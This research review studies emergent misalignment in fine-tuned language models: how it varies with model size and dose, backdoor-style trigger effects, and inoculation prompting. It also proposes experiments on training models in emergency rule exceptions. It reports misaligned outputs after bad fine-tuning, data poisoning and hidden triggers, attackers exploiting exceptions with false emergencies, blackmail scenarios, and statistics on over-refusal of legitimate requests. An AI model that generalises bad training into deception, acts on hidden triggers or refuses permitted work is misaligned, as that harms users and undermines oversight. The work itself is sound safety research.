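Scoring the behaviours separately matters because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the usual 8 questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A varied training set could therefore add a new kind of misbehaviour without changing the rate on those questions.

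Three of the 13 training datasets cover 9 to 14 subjects each. They teach a model to be evil, make up facts, or flatter users. The average shift was 0.31 for made-up facts and 0.33 for flattery, more than twice the shift for wrong financial advice. On the usual 8 questions, training on wrong financial advice had looked slightly worse than training on either. At first sight, this suggests that training on many subjects spreads misbehaviour further than the usual test can detect.

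The comparison has too many other differences to support that conclusion. The datasets teach different behaviours, and the one for flattery has about 10,000 examples. Because the datasets cover so many subjects, the benchmark removes about half of its items and averages over five behaviours instead of eight. It leaves out help with weapons, which generally changed least in the other experiments, and this tends to raise the average. The benchmark also never removes items without a clear subject, even though all three datasets contain examples of that kind. Comparing training on one subject with training on 14, using the same behaviour, number of examples and test items, would remove most of these problems.

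## Do larger models need a smaller dose?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Larger models often become more misaligned than smaller ones after training on the same bad advice, but there are clear exceptions. Almost every study compares models at a single dose, which doesn't show whether a larger model would need fewer bad examples.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose that the misalignment rate after *n* bad examples is

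*R*(*n*) = *R*ₘ*n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *R*ₘ is the highest rate that this kind of data can produce and *k* is the number of examples that produces half of it. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Model | *R*ₘ | *k* | Rate after 6,000 examples | Rate after 100 examples | Examples needed for a rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 300 | 19% | 5% | 100 |
| B | 40% | 300 | 38% | 10% | 43 |
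| C | 20% | 50 | 20% | 13% | 17 |

C needs the fewest examples to become misaligned, and after 100 examples it is the most misaligned of the three. In a study that trained all three models only on 6,000 examples, B would look the most vulnerable, and A and C would look about the same.

### From 4 billion to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the widest range of model sizes, using their 12 open models and GPT-4o. For each model, they measured the difference in alignment score (out of 10) between a copy trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. The secure-code control matters because any fine-tuning can make a model less aligned. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time after training on secure code.

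Larger models tended to have a larger gap between the two copies (*r* = 0.67, *p* = 0.012). Only two open models had a significant gap on both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. The table shows each model's gap, averaged over the available seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.12 |
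| GPT-4o | 200B (estimate) | 2.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | 0.00 |

The four largest models account for most of the correlation. The correlation calculated from the averages in the table is about 0.79 for all 13 models, somewhat above the published figure, but only about 0.3 for the nine models below 200B. A correlation that small could easily be due to chance with so few models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few very large models, or differences between model families, could explain their result.

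Models of the same size also have very different gaps. The two Llama models with 70B parameters have gaps of 1.53 and −0.02, and one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has twice the gap of the other. How to measure size is also debatable, because DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, but counting only the active ones would make these two models much smaller.

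With reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment was stronger (*r* = 0.90), and larger models also lost more truthfulness (*r* = 0.72). But even the 4B-parameter model became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that models may need a certain capacity before emergent misalignment appears reliably, but their medical results show that any such threshold depends on the data. They didn't publish the medical gap for each model, so it is unclear whether the largest models account for the medical correlation too.

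### Much smaller models can become misaligned

Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with as few as 0.5B parameters can become broadly misaligned. They trained nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the largest with 32B parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became misaligned after training on each dataset. A Llama model with 1B parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, while 95% of its answers were coherent. Misalignment rose only weakly with size, and the Gemma models were much less affected than the others.

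Paulo and colleagues also found that training on bad advice misaligned all 11 models they tested, which ranged from about 1B to 14B parameters, so small size alone doesn't protect a model.

Craig Dickson found a trend in the opposite direction in 2025, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. Among models with 1B to 32B parameters, the larger ones tended to be less misaligned (correlation strength 0.63, *p* = 0.07). This is weak evidence against a size effect, because misalignment rates were low throughout and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real trend.

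Comparing models within one family avoids some of the differences in architecture and earlier training. The table adds results from James Chua and colleagues (2025), as reported by Schreiber and Goldstein, and from the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues. The first two rows give misalignment rates, and the last two give the average shift across the benchmark's behaviours, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

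| Study and family | Bad data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Medical advice | 7B: 19.8% | 32B: 35.4% |
| Chua and colleagues, Qwen3 | Medical advice | 8B: 0% to 9% | 32B: about 42% |
| Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3 | Average of 13 datasets | 8B: 0.236 | 32B: 0.197 |
| Domingues and colleagues, Gemma 3 | Average of 13 datasets | 4B: 0.217 | 12B: 0.220 |

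The larger Qwen model was clearly worse in both medical comparisons. In the benchmark, however, the smaller Qwen3 model was slightly worse, and the two Gemma models were nearly tied. Across all eight models in the benchmark, from 4B to 70B, the correlation between size and the average shift is close to zero (about −0.06). The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, is a fifth the size of the largest.

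### Can the training or the scoring explain the conflict?

**The kind of data** explains much of the disagreement over whether smaller models become misaligned. Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but bad medical advice had a strong effect on the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar contrast in 12 open models. The format of the examples probably contributes too, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that rewriting bad advice as code weakened its effect with model size unchanged.

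A model's earlier training can also determine how it responds to training on insecure code. Turner and colleagues note that this data misaligned the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B but not the ordinary chat version, although both have the same number of parameters.

Differences in training data may also explain part of the conflict between the two Qwen3 comparisons. Chua and colleagues' figures are for medical advice, while the benchmark averages over very different datasets, including insecure code, flattery and made-up facts. Model size could matter for only some of these datasets, which an average would hide. The studies also used different tests, which may contribute to the conflict.

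**Learning rate** is harder to rule out. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a different rate for each model, using rules based on earlier scaling research, so size and learning rate changed together. This could matter a lot, because reducing the rate for GPT-4o removed about three quarters of its misalignment gap. If their rules gave larger models lower rates, as such rules often do, the true effect of size could be greater than the correlation suggests.

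Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, but models trained at the same rate can still fit the bad data to different degrees, which affects how misaligned they become. Zhang and colleagues warn that comparisons between datasets often overlook the learning rate, and the same warning applies to comparisons between model sizes. A larger model that ends up more misaligned may be more prone to generalise from bad advice, or it may just have learned the advice better.

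Leaving incoherent answers out of the scoring can distort a comparison between models. In the benchmark, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 12.9 points in Qwen3-32B, so the scoring lost more of the smaller model's answers. This could make the smaller model look better or worse, depending on which answers became incoherent.

Lost coherence can't explain the misalignment that Turner and colleagues found in small models, because nearly all the answers were still coherent. Lost capability, however, may have raised the score of Ministral-3-14B. Its average result on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions fell by 6.7 percentage points, and a less capable model may give worse answers without any change in its goals. Lost capability probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but was only moderately misaligned.

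### Do better-aligned models decline more?

Another possible explanation is that larger models start out better aligned and so have more alignment to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher alignment scores before training declined more after training on insecure code (*r* = −0.60). The relationship was just as strong after they controlled for size.

Some of this pattern could arise simply because the decline is calculated from the starting score. If every model ended training with a score of 6, one that started at 9 would lose three points and one that started at 7 would lose one. The starting score would then predict the decline perfectly, even though it had no influence on the final score. The reported *p*-value of 0.002 is also probably too low. It is consistent with a calculation that counts all 23 training runs separately, but these came from only 12 models, and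 runs of the same model aren't independent.

The secure-code control is a better test. A model's starting alignment didn't predict the gap between its copies trained on secure and insecure code (*r* = −0.15, *p* = 0.50). In discussing limitations, Schreiber and Goldstein therefore conclude that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, while insecure code adds a roughly constant amount of harm. The correlation with size also concerns this gap, so starting alignment is unlikely to explain that correlation.

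### Models released in 2026

The two newest models in the benchmark, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, were the least affected, with average shifts of 0.079 and 0.001. Both have more parameters than four of the six older models, so vulnerability did not simply increase with size. Better training methods may explain the result, but two models are too few to establish that.

The result for Qwen3.8 may come from the adapter. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, a mechanism that relates words to one another. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapter left unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited the effect of training. They confirmed that the adapters had finished learning and were active during the test, so the training hadn't failed.

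Gemma 4 was less resistant than its average suggests. Its shift for deception was 0.425, while none of its other shifts exceeded 0.07. The models in the benchmark gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before training. From those starting rates, a shift of 0.425 means a rise of about 13 to 23 percentage points.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability in newer models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) divides 17 fine-tuned models by score on a general capability index instead of by size. The five highest-scoring models include both Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about 75 times as many parameters. If ability makes a model more likely to generalise from bad examples, comparing models by size could miss the effect.

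### Do larger models need fewer examples?

No published experiment appears to vary both model size and the number of bad examples while measuring broad misalignment. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, tested very small doses only on OLMo 3 7B.

The copies that Schreiber and Goldstein saved during training give some indirect evidence. With medical advice, the last copy without a significant misalignment gap came at step 3 for both Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.1, although DeepSeek-V3.1 is about 168 times as large. The last such copy came at step 2.8 on average across the six models with at least 70B parameters, counting the one model with no such copy as zero, and at step 3.0 across the six smaller models.

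Model size strongly predicted how misaligned the models became on medical advice, but it didn't clearly predict how soon the misalignment appeared. However, the measurement is coarse. If each step added 128 examples, a difference of 50 or 100 examples between models could go unnoticed.

With insecure code, misalignment appeared earlier in some of the largest models. The last safe checkpoint was at step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, and at steps 28 and 32 in the affected runs of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base. But it was at step 36 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1. A stronger effect reaches statistical significance sooner, so early detection may only reflect how misaligned the model eventually became.

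Earlier research on data poisoning varied model size and dose together, but it measured the behaviour that the poisoned examples taught directly rather than broad misalignment. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that larger models were easier to poison and needed fewer training iterations. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but the trend reversed in the Gemma 2 family.

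In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of model size depended on the share of poisoned data. The lowest nonzero share they tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples. Souly and colleagues found that simple backdoors required about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested.

A direct test could build on *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters using identical settings. Training each size on 50, 150 and 500 bad examples would show whether the larger models need fewer. The test would need to be repeated at each dose with different random selections of examples, because the most influential examples differ from model to model.

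## What do the curves imply for training in a few emergency exceptions?

The curves suggest that training a model on a few emergency exceptions would hardly change how it answers ordinary questions, but they don't rule out misconduct when a prompt mentions an emergency. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to break a rule in emergencies and then tested it for broad misalignment, so forecasts have to rely on related cases. In the closest one, models learned to write insecure code for people who said they were teaching a course.

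### Why a developer might want exceptions

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an attack on its own systems. Its staff first asked models hosted by other companies to analyse the attackers' commands and code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on Hugging Face's own computers. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack.

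A developer could train a model to help in such cases even though it normally refuses. But an attacker can claim to be a defender, so the model would also have to learn when the exception doesn't apply.

Models available in early 2026 rarely made exceptions of a related kind. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model versions from seven families to help users get round rules that don't deserve obedience, such as unjust rules or rules with a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, counting as refusals answers that offered sympathy or alternatives but not the requested help. They helped in 22.7% of the cases with a justified exception, some of which were urgent.

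Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because more than half of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. The refusal rate was still 59.6% among the other requests. The study tests whether a model will help a user break someone else's rule, so it doesn't show how often a model would break its own rules.

Training models to refuse under any pressure might also make them misbehave near forbidden subjects, as simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, though this is a conjecture based on one incident. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the opposite danger in a hypothetical example, where a defence ministry fine-tunes a model to refuse less often and ends up with one that deceives its users.

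### How exception data differ from misconduct data

In most of the data behind the curves, the assistant gives harmful answers for no stated reason. In emergency-exception data, it breaks a rule for a good reason, such as giving a user's address to an ambulance crew to try to save that user's life. Emergent misalignment may depend on the kind of character that the training examples imply, and the emergency examples imply a much better character than the harmful answers do.

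Every exception also contains an emergency cue, which mixtures of wrong and correct health answers lack. The cue lets the model learn to behave differently only in emergencies, so any unwanted change in its behaviour could also be confined to emergency prompts.

A developer would probably also include matched cases in which the assistant keeps the rule. For instance, one caller might want the address to deliver flowers, and another might claim an emergency but refuse to say what happened. Pairing such cases with real emergencies can teach a model where the exception ends. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a small model trained on pairs of situations that differ in one condition, which changes the correct action. On new pairs, the model chose correctly in both situations 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% without this training. The rules were artificial, and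 the experiment didn't test for misalignment.

Matched cases that teach the model to reserve the exception for emergencies could also tie an unwanted trait more closely to emergency wording. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, matched good data strengthened the link between a trigger and an unwanted trait.

### Reasons to expect little harm

If a developer's training set has 20,000 examples and 200 of them are emergency exceptions, the exceptions make up 1% of the data. GPT-4o failed the usual test only when at least 25% of its training data was bad advice, and that advice was unjustified. Most of the developer's other 19,800 examples would be ordinary good data, and in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, much less of it removed most of the measured misalignment.

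The justification should also help, as it did when users asked for insecure code for a security course. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a request makes the insecure code less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. By the same logic, a model that already treats helping an ambulance crew as normal would need to change very little to learn the exception.

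This protection probably requires the emergency to explain why the model breaks the rule. Tan and colleagues compared several system prompts during training on insecure code. A prompt stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors greatly reduced broad misalignment. A similar prompt stating only that users often ask for code did not. An exception for "priority requests" that doesn't indicate what makes them urgent might therefore give the model a trigger for breaking the rule but no reason to break it.

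### Reasons for concern

Even when only 1% of the training data is rule-breaking, it can contain enough examples to matter. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred pieces of bad career advice were enough to misalign a model, though its training included no good data.

The low rates on standard questions are also less reassuring when the exceptions share a cue. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment that trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful examples containing a trigger. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Rephrased triggers had a similar effect. So a meaningful cue can hide misalignment even when the training set contains no good examples.

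Audits of finished models can also miss serious problems. Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks of Claude Mythos 5 had not indicated misalignment as severe as the model later showed in a cybersecurity incident. As far as anyone knows, exception training wasn't the cause, but the case shows the risk of relying on a clean result.

The two arguments are largely compatible, because the first mostly concerns ordinary prompts and the second concerns prompts that mention an emergency. They conflict over how much a good reason protects a model when the prompt contains the cue. The experiments on teaching code test this.

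### Insecure code for a course

Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' examples of insecure code requested for teaching, and another seven on secure code. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the 8 standard questions.

The researchers then rewrote the questions to resemble the teaching requests, adding that the user was preparing materials for a class, that the answer would contain no intentional errors and that the purpose was legitimate. With this wording, the copies trained on teaching code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. The rate for copies trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the wording alone can't explain the change.

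GPT-4o did much better after the same training, giving misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching wording and 0.4% with a code template. When it was trained on insecure code without a justification, prompts that hinted at programming had raised its misalignment rate to 65%. The prompts may not have been identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the justification protected GPT-4o even when the context resembled its training data.

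A good reason can therefore remove most of the broad misalignment in one model and leave a noticeable amount in another. Every training example in these experiments was insecure code, a far larger dose than a developer would use for emergencies. But the experiments included no matched good examples to strengthen the link between the teaching wording and the misbehaviour.

### What inoculation prompting adds

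Inoculation prompts also give the model an explanation for bad behaviour, and researchers have tested more wordings of them. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice, using a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The average misalignment rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

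The 48.1% overstates the danger for emergency exceptions, because the model was prompted to be malicious. Dubiński and colleagues' result with harmless prompts is more worrying. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the same "evil" prompt, then told it to be truth-seeking or honest. These instructions also drew misaligned answers from the model, but not from the original model or from models trained on secure code.

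Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can act as a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual answer format. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When a later prompt forbade unexpected characters, some of the trained models still said their name was Hitler if the question asked for that format.

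*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar for a made-up marker word. Models often still showed misaligned behaviour when researchers negated the prompt containing the word or replaced the word with an English synonym, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Developers who train in emergency exceptions should therefore also test prompts such as "this is only a drill" and "there is no emergency".

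Having the model write its own training examples could reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, using the model's own answers didn't help.

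Adding written reasoning to the examples also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the training prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning included in the training data and 6.3% with it removed. An earlier dataset, written without reasoning, had led to a rate of 18.4%. The reasoning therefore accounts for only 3.2 points of the improvement over that dataset, and most of it came from some other difference between the datasets.

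*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives more support for teaching reasons. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the model's values lowered it to about 3%.

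Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This suggests that developers could also teach emergency exceptions with data in which the assistant discusses when a nurse or an engineer should break a rule, but never breaks one itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would produce the right exceptions.

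A model's earlier training could also affect what it learns from the exceptions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different principles they should follow, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The same 200 exceptions might therefore teach one model that lives matter more than privacy, and another that rules are optional under pressure.

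### Separating the exception from misconduct

After exception training, a model should break the rule in a real emergency. Counting every broken rule as misalignment would therefore misclassify the intended behavior, but excluding all rule-breaking in emergencies would leave out misconduct that the training didn't intend.

Suppose an ambulance crew asks an AI assistant for a user's address. Giving the address is the intended exception. If the assistant also reveals the user's messages or deletes the record of the request, it has extended the exception to other rules. If it gives the address to a stranger who vaguely claims urgency, it has misjudged what counts as an emergency. If a mention of an ambulance makes it recommend fraud to someone who needs money, it is broadly misaligned in the sense used by Betley and colleagues.

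*ContextAdapt* (2026) measures errors of judgement by testing whether language models apply documented exceptions to professional rules. The tests include cases with too little evidence and cases near the boundary. The models missed an exception that applied in 3.5% of the relevant responses and used one that didn't apply in 1.3%.

Even 1.3% could be too high for a security system. If each false story had a 1.3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 stories would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.987⁵⁰, or about 48%.

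Broad misalignment needs a separate measure, because emergency wording could change the answers of any model. Let *r* be the misalignment rate on unrelated questions. The extra misalignment that comes from the exceptions and appears only with the cue is

*D* = (*r*(exception model, emergency wording) − *r*(exception model, ordinary wording)) − (*r*(control, emergency wording) − *r*(control, ordinary wording))

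The control is a model trained on examples of the same emergencies in which the rule is followed. The teaching-code experiment with GPT-4.1 used secure code as the control. Three of the four rates were near zero and the fourth was 7.1%, so *D* was about 7 percentage points.

### 200 exceptions among 20,000 examples

Suppose a developer trains a model once on 20,000 examples. In 200 of them, the assistant gives an address to emergency services. The other 19,800 are ordinary conversations and matched cases in which the assistant keeps the address private. The table shows predictions based on the closest results.

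| Evidence | Closest condition | Prediction for the 200 exceptions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 poisoned documents were enough, 100 were not | The model may learn the intended exception | Gibberish is easier to learn than judging an emergency |
| Wang and colleagues | No misaligned answers at a share of 5% | Ordinary questions look safe | The bad data had no cue and no justification |
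| Paulo and colleagues | Between 59 and 295 pieces of bad advice were enough | Broad misalignment is possible | There was no good data |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 bad examples added to 10,000 | Honesty under pressure may fall | The medical advice was simply wrong |
| Clarke and colleagues | 200 old bird names among 5,000 examples | Emergency wording may become a strong trigger | The trait was harmless and the share was 4% |
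| Dubiński and colleagues, Hitler data | 90 examples among 3,090 | Emergency wording may bring out misaligned answers | The character was evil, and training repeated each example seven times |

For ordinary questions, the results on the share of bad data are the most relevant, because this training set is also mostly good data. They suggest a misalignment rate near zero. Wang and colleagues didn't test shares below 5%, but a smaller share of the same kind of bad data should have a smaller effect.

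The results on example counts apply mainly to the exception itself. Like a backdoor, the exception depends on a cue that is missing from most other examples, so adding ordinary conversations shouldn't weaken it much. The curve for bad career advice doesn't apply to broad misalignment here, because the models trained on that advice had no good examples and no reason to treat the bad ones as special cases.

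The honesty result comes from training with the same share of bad examples as this case and half as many of them. However, the bad advice had no justification, unlike the emergency exceptions, and training on ordinary data alone also changed the honesty scores considerably. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that dishonesty persists when little of the data is bad, but becomes less severe as the share falls. Testing honesty in this case would be sensible, though a 20% drop isn't the most likely outcome.

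The Hitler experiment is the closest match in the number and share of examples for unrelated questions in emergency wording. Its models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time with the unusual answer format and no inoculation prompt, and they behaved normally without the format. However, each of the 90 examples appeared seven times in training, for a total of 630 appearances, compared with 200 in the emergency case. Playing Hitler is also much more obviously connected to extreme views than helping an ambulance crew is.

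Batch size could matter too. With 16 examples per batch, training takes 1,250 steps, and about 15% of the batches include an exception. With 128 examples per batch, training takes about 156 steps, and 72% of the batches include an exception. In some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, small batches kept a hidden trait from appearing when bad examples were scarce.

The model could also seem to learn the exception and then lose it. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in small networks that learned a mathematical curve with some exceptions. When 2.5% of the examples were exceptions, the networks first moved towards them, then fell back towards the general rule, and later recovered. When 40% were exceptions, the relapse almost disappeared. If language models behave similarly, a single test midway through training could be misleading.

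The model will most likely show no misalignment on the standard test, learn the exception partly or fully, and give misaligned answers to between zero and a few percent of unrelated questions in emergency wording. This estimate is based mainly on the teaching-code results, in which two models had misalignment rates of 0.3% and 7.1% after training on far more justified rule-breaking examples. Those rates aren't an upper limit, because the matched cases could strengthen the effect of the emergency cue. The model-size curves don't narrow the range, since no study has varied model size and the number of justified exceptions together.

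### Designing the missing experiment

A direct experiment should vary the number of distinct exceptions and their share of the training examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed. With 1,250 steps and a batch size of 16, the model processes 20,000 examples. If a fraction *s* of these are exceptions, *n* of them distinct, each distinct exception appears 20,000*s*/*n* times. The table gives this number.

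| Share of exceptions | 50 distinct | 200 distinct | 1,000 distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1 | Not possible |
| 5% | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 5 |

Each row varies the count at a fixed share, and each column varies the share at a fixed count. Both changes necessarily alter how often each exception repeats, but the grid would still show whether the effect depends on the number of distinct exceptions or the total number of times exceptions appear in training.

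Each of the eight possible combinations needs three groups of models:

- **Emergency exceptions:** the assistant breaks the rule because of a real emergency.
- **No emergency:** the assistant does the same thing, but the request gives no emergency or other good reason.
- **Rule kept:** the emergency is the same, but the assistant keeps the address private and connects the crew to a person who can release it.

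The second group shows how much the justification protects the model. The third shows whether emergency wording has an effect by itself. The assistant in that group should still help the crew, because training it to abandon someone in danger could cause a different kind of misalignment.

With three random seeds for each group, the grid requires 72 runs. These runs could use the smallest of three models from one family, such as the 4B, 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5. Testing the two larger models with 200 exceptions, at shares of 1% and 5%, would add 36 runs. The researchers should record how well each model has learned the exceptions, so that they don't mistake faster learning for a greater tendency to generalise.

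To test variety, they could keep 200 exceptions at a share of 1% and change what those exceptions cover. The main grid would use one rule and one kind of emergency. A second version would use the same rule with ten kinds of emergency, and a third would use ten rules and ten kinds of emergency. This adds 18 runs, for a total of 126, compared with the 104 models that Domingues and colleagues trained. In a few more runs, they could replace the matched cases with general chat to test whether the matched cases strengthen the effect of the cue.

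Every model should then face four kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A friend asks for the address to send a gift | The assistant breaks the rule without an emergency |
| False or weak emergencies | A caller says it is urgent but gives no details | The assistant accepts a poor excuse |
| Other rules | An ambulance crew asks for the user's private messages | The exception spreads to another rule |
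| Unrelated questions in emergency wording | Someone waiting for an ambulance asks how to make money quickly | The answer is broadly misaligned |

The ordinary prompts should also include unrelated questions without emergency wording, because calculating *D* requires them. Both versions should use about 3,000 different questions, because an effect well below 1% could matter in a widely used system. Measuring the log-probability margin could reveal even smaller changes.

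Some of the false emergencies used in testing should be more dramatic than any in the training data. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained small networks to choose between completing a task and observing a rule. In situations where the rule should always hold, they then doubled the task's value, taking it beyond the highest level seen in training. An ordinary network had an 8% probability of breaking the rule, compared with 43% for a network with an extra input marking those situations. The result comes from toy networks, but it is a reason not to assume that an explicit emergency label will make a language model's behaviour more predictable.

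It is impossible to test every emergency wording, but a model's activations can help researchers choose. Kwon and colleagues measured how closely each test prompt resembled the training context inside the model just before it answered. For a system prompt *t*, their score is the average over several questions *q* of

cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), *μ*)

where *h* is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and *μ* is its average over the training examples. The rank correlation between this score and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in a 7B model and 0.77 in a 14B model. A comparison of the prompts' text gave only 0.67 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues reported the layer with the highest correlation, which probably flatters their method, and the study doesn't show that the similarity causes the misbehaviour. For choosing test prompts, however, a useful prediction is enough.

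Unlike someone who inherits unknown bad data, a developer who wrote the emergency cue knows what to look for. The developer could also use the cue to help prevent the problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy for inoculated models that trains them to give the same answers with the training prompt as without it. For emergency exceptions, the developer would add unrelated questions in emergency wording, paired with the model's normal answers. The experiment could include a group with this extra data.

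If the exception group did no worse than the rule-kept group on unrelated questions in emergency wording, while the no-emergency group was clearly more misaligned, the justification would explain the difference between the two groups that broke the rule. If the exception group was worse only when the emergency wording was present, that wording would be triggering misalignment despite the good reason for breaking the rule. If both groups that broke the rule were equally misaligned, the justification would have made no measurable difference, and the curves from ordinary misconduct would apply better to emergency exceptions than the teaching-code results suggest.
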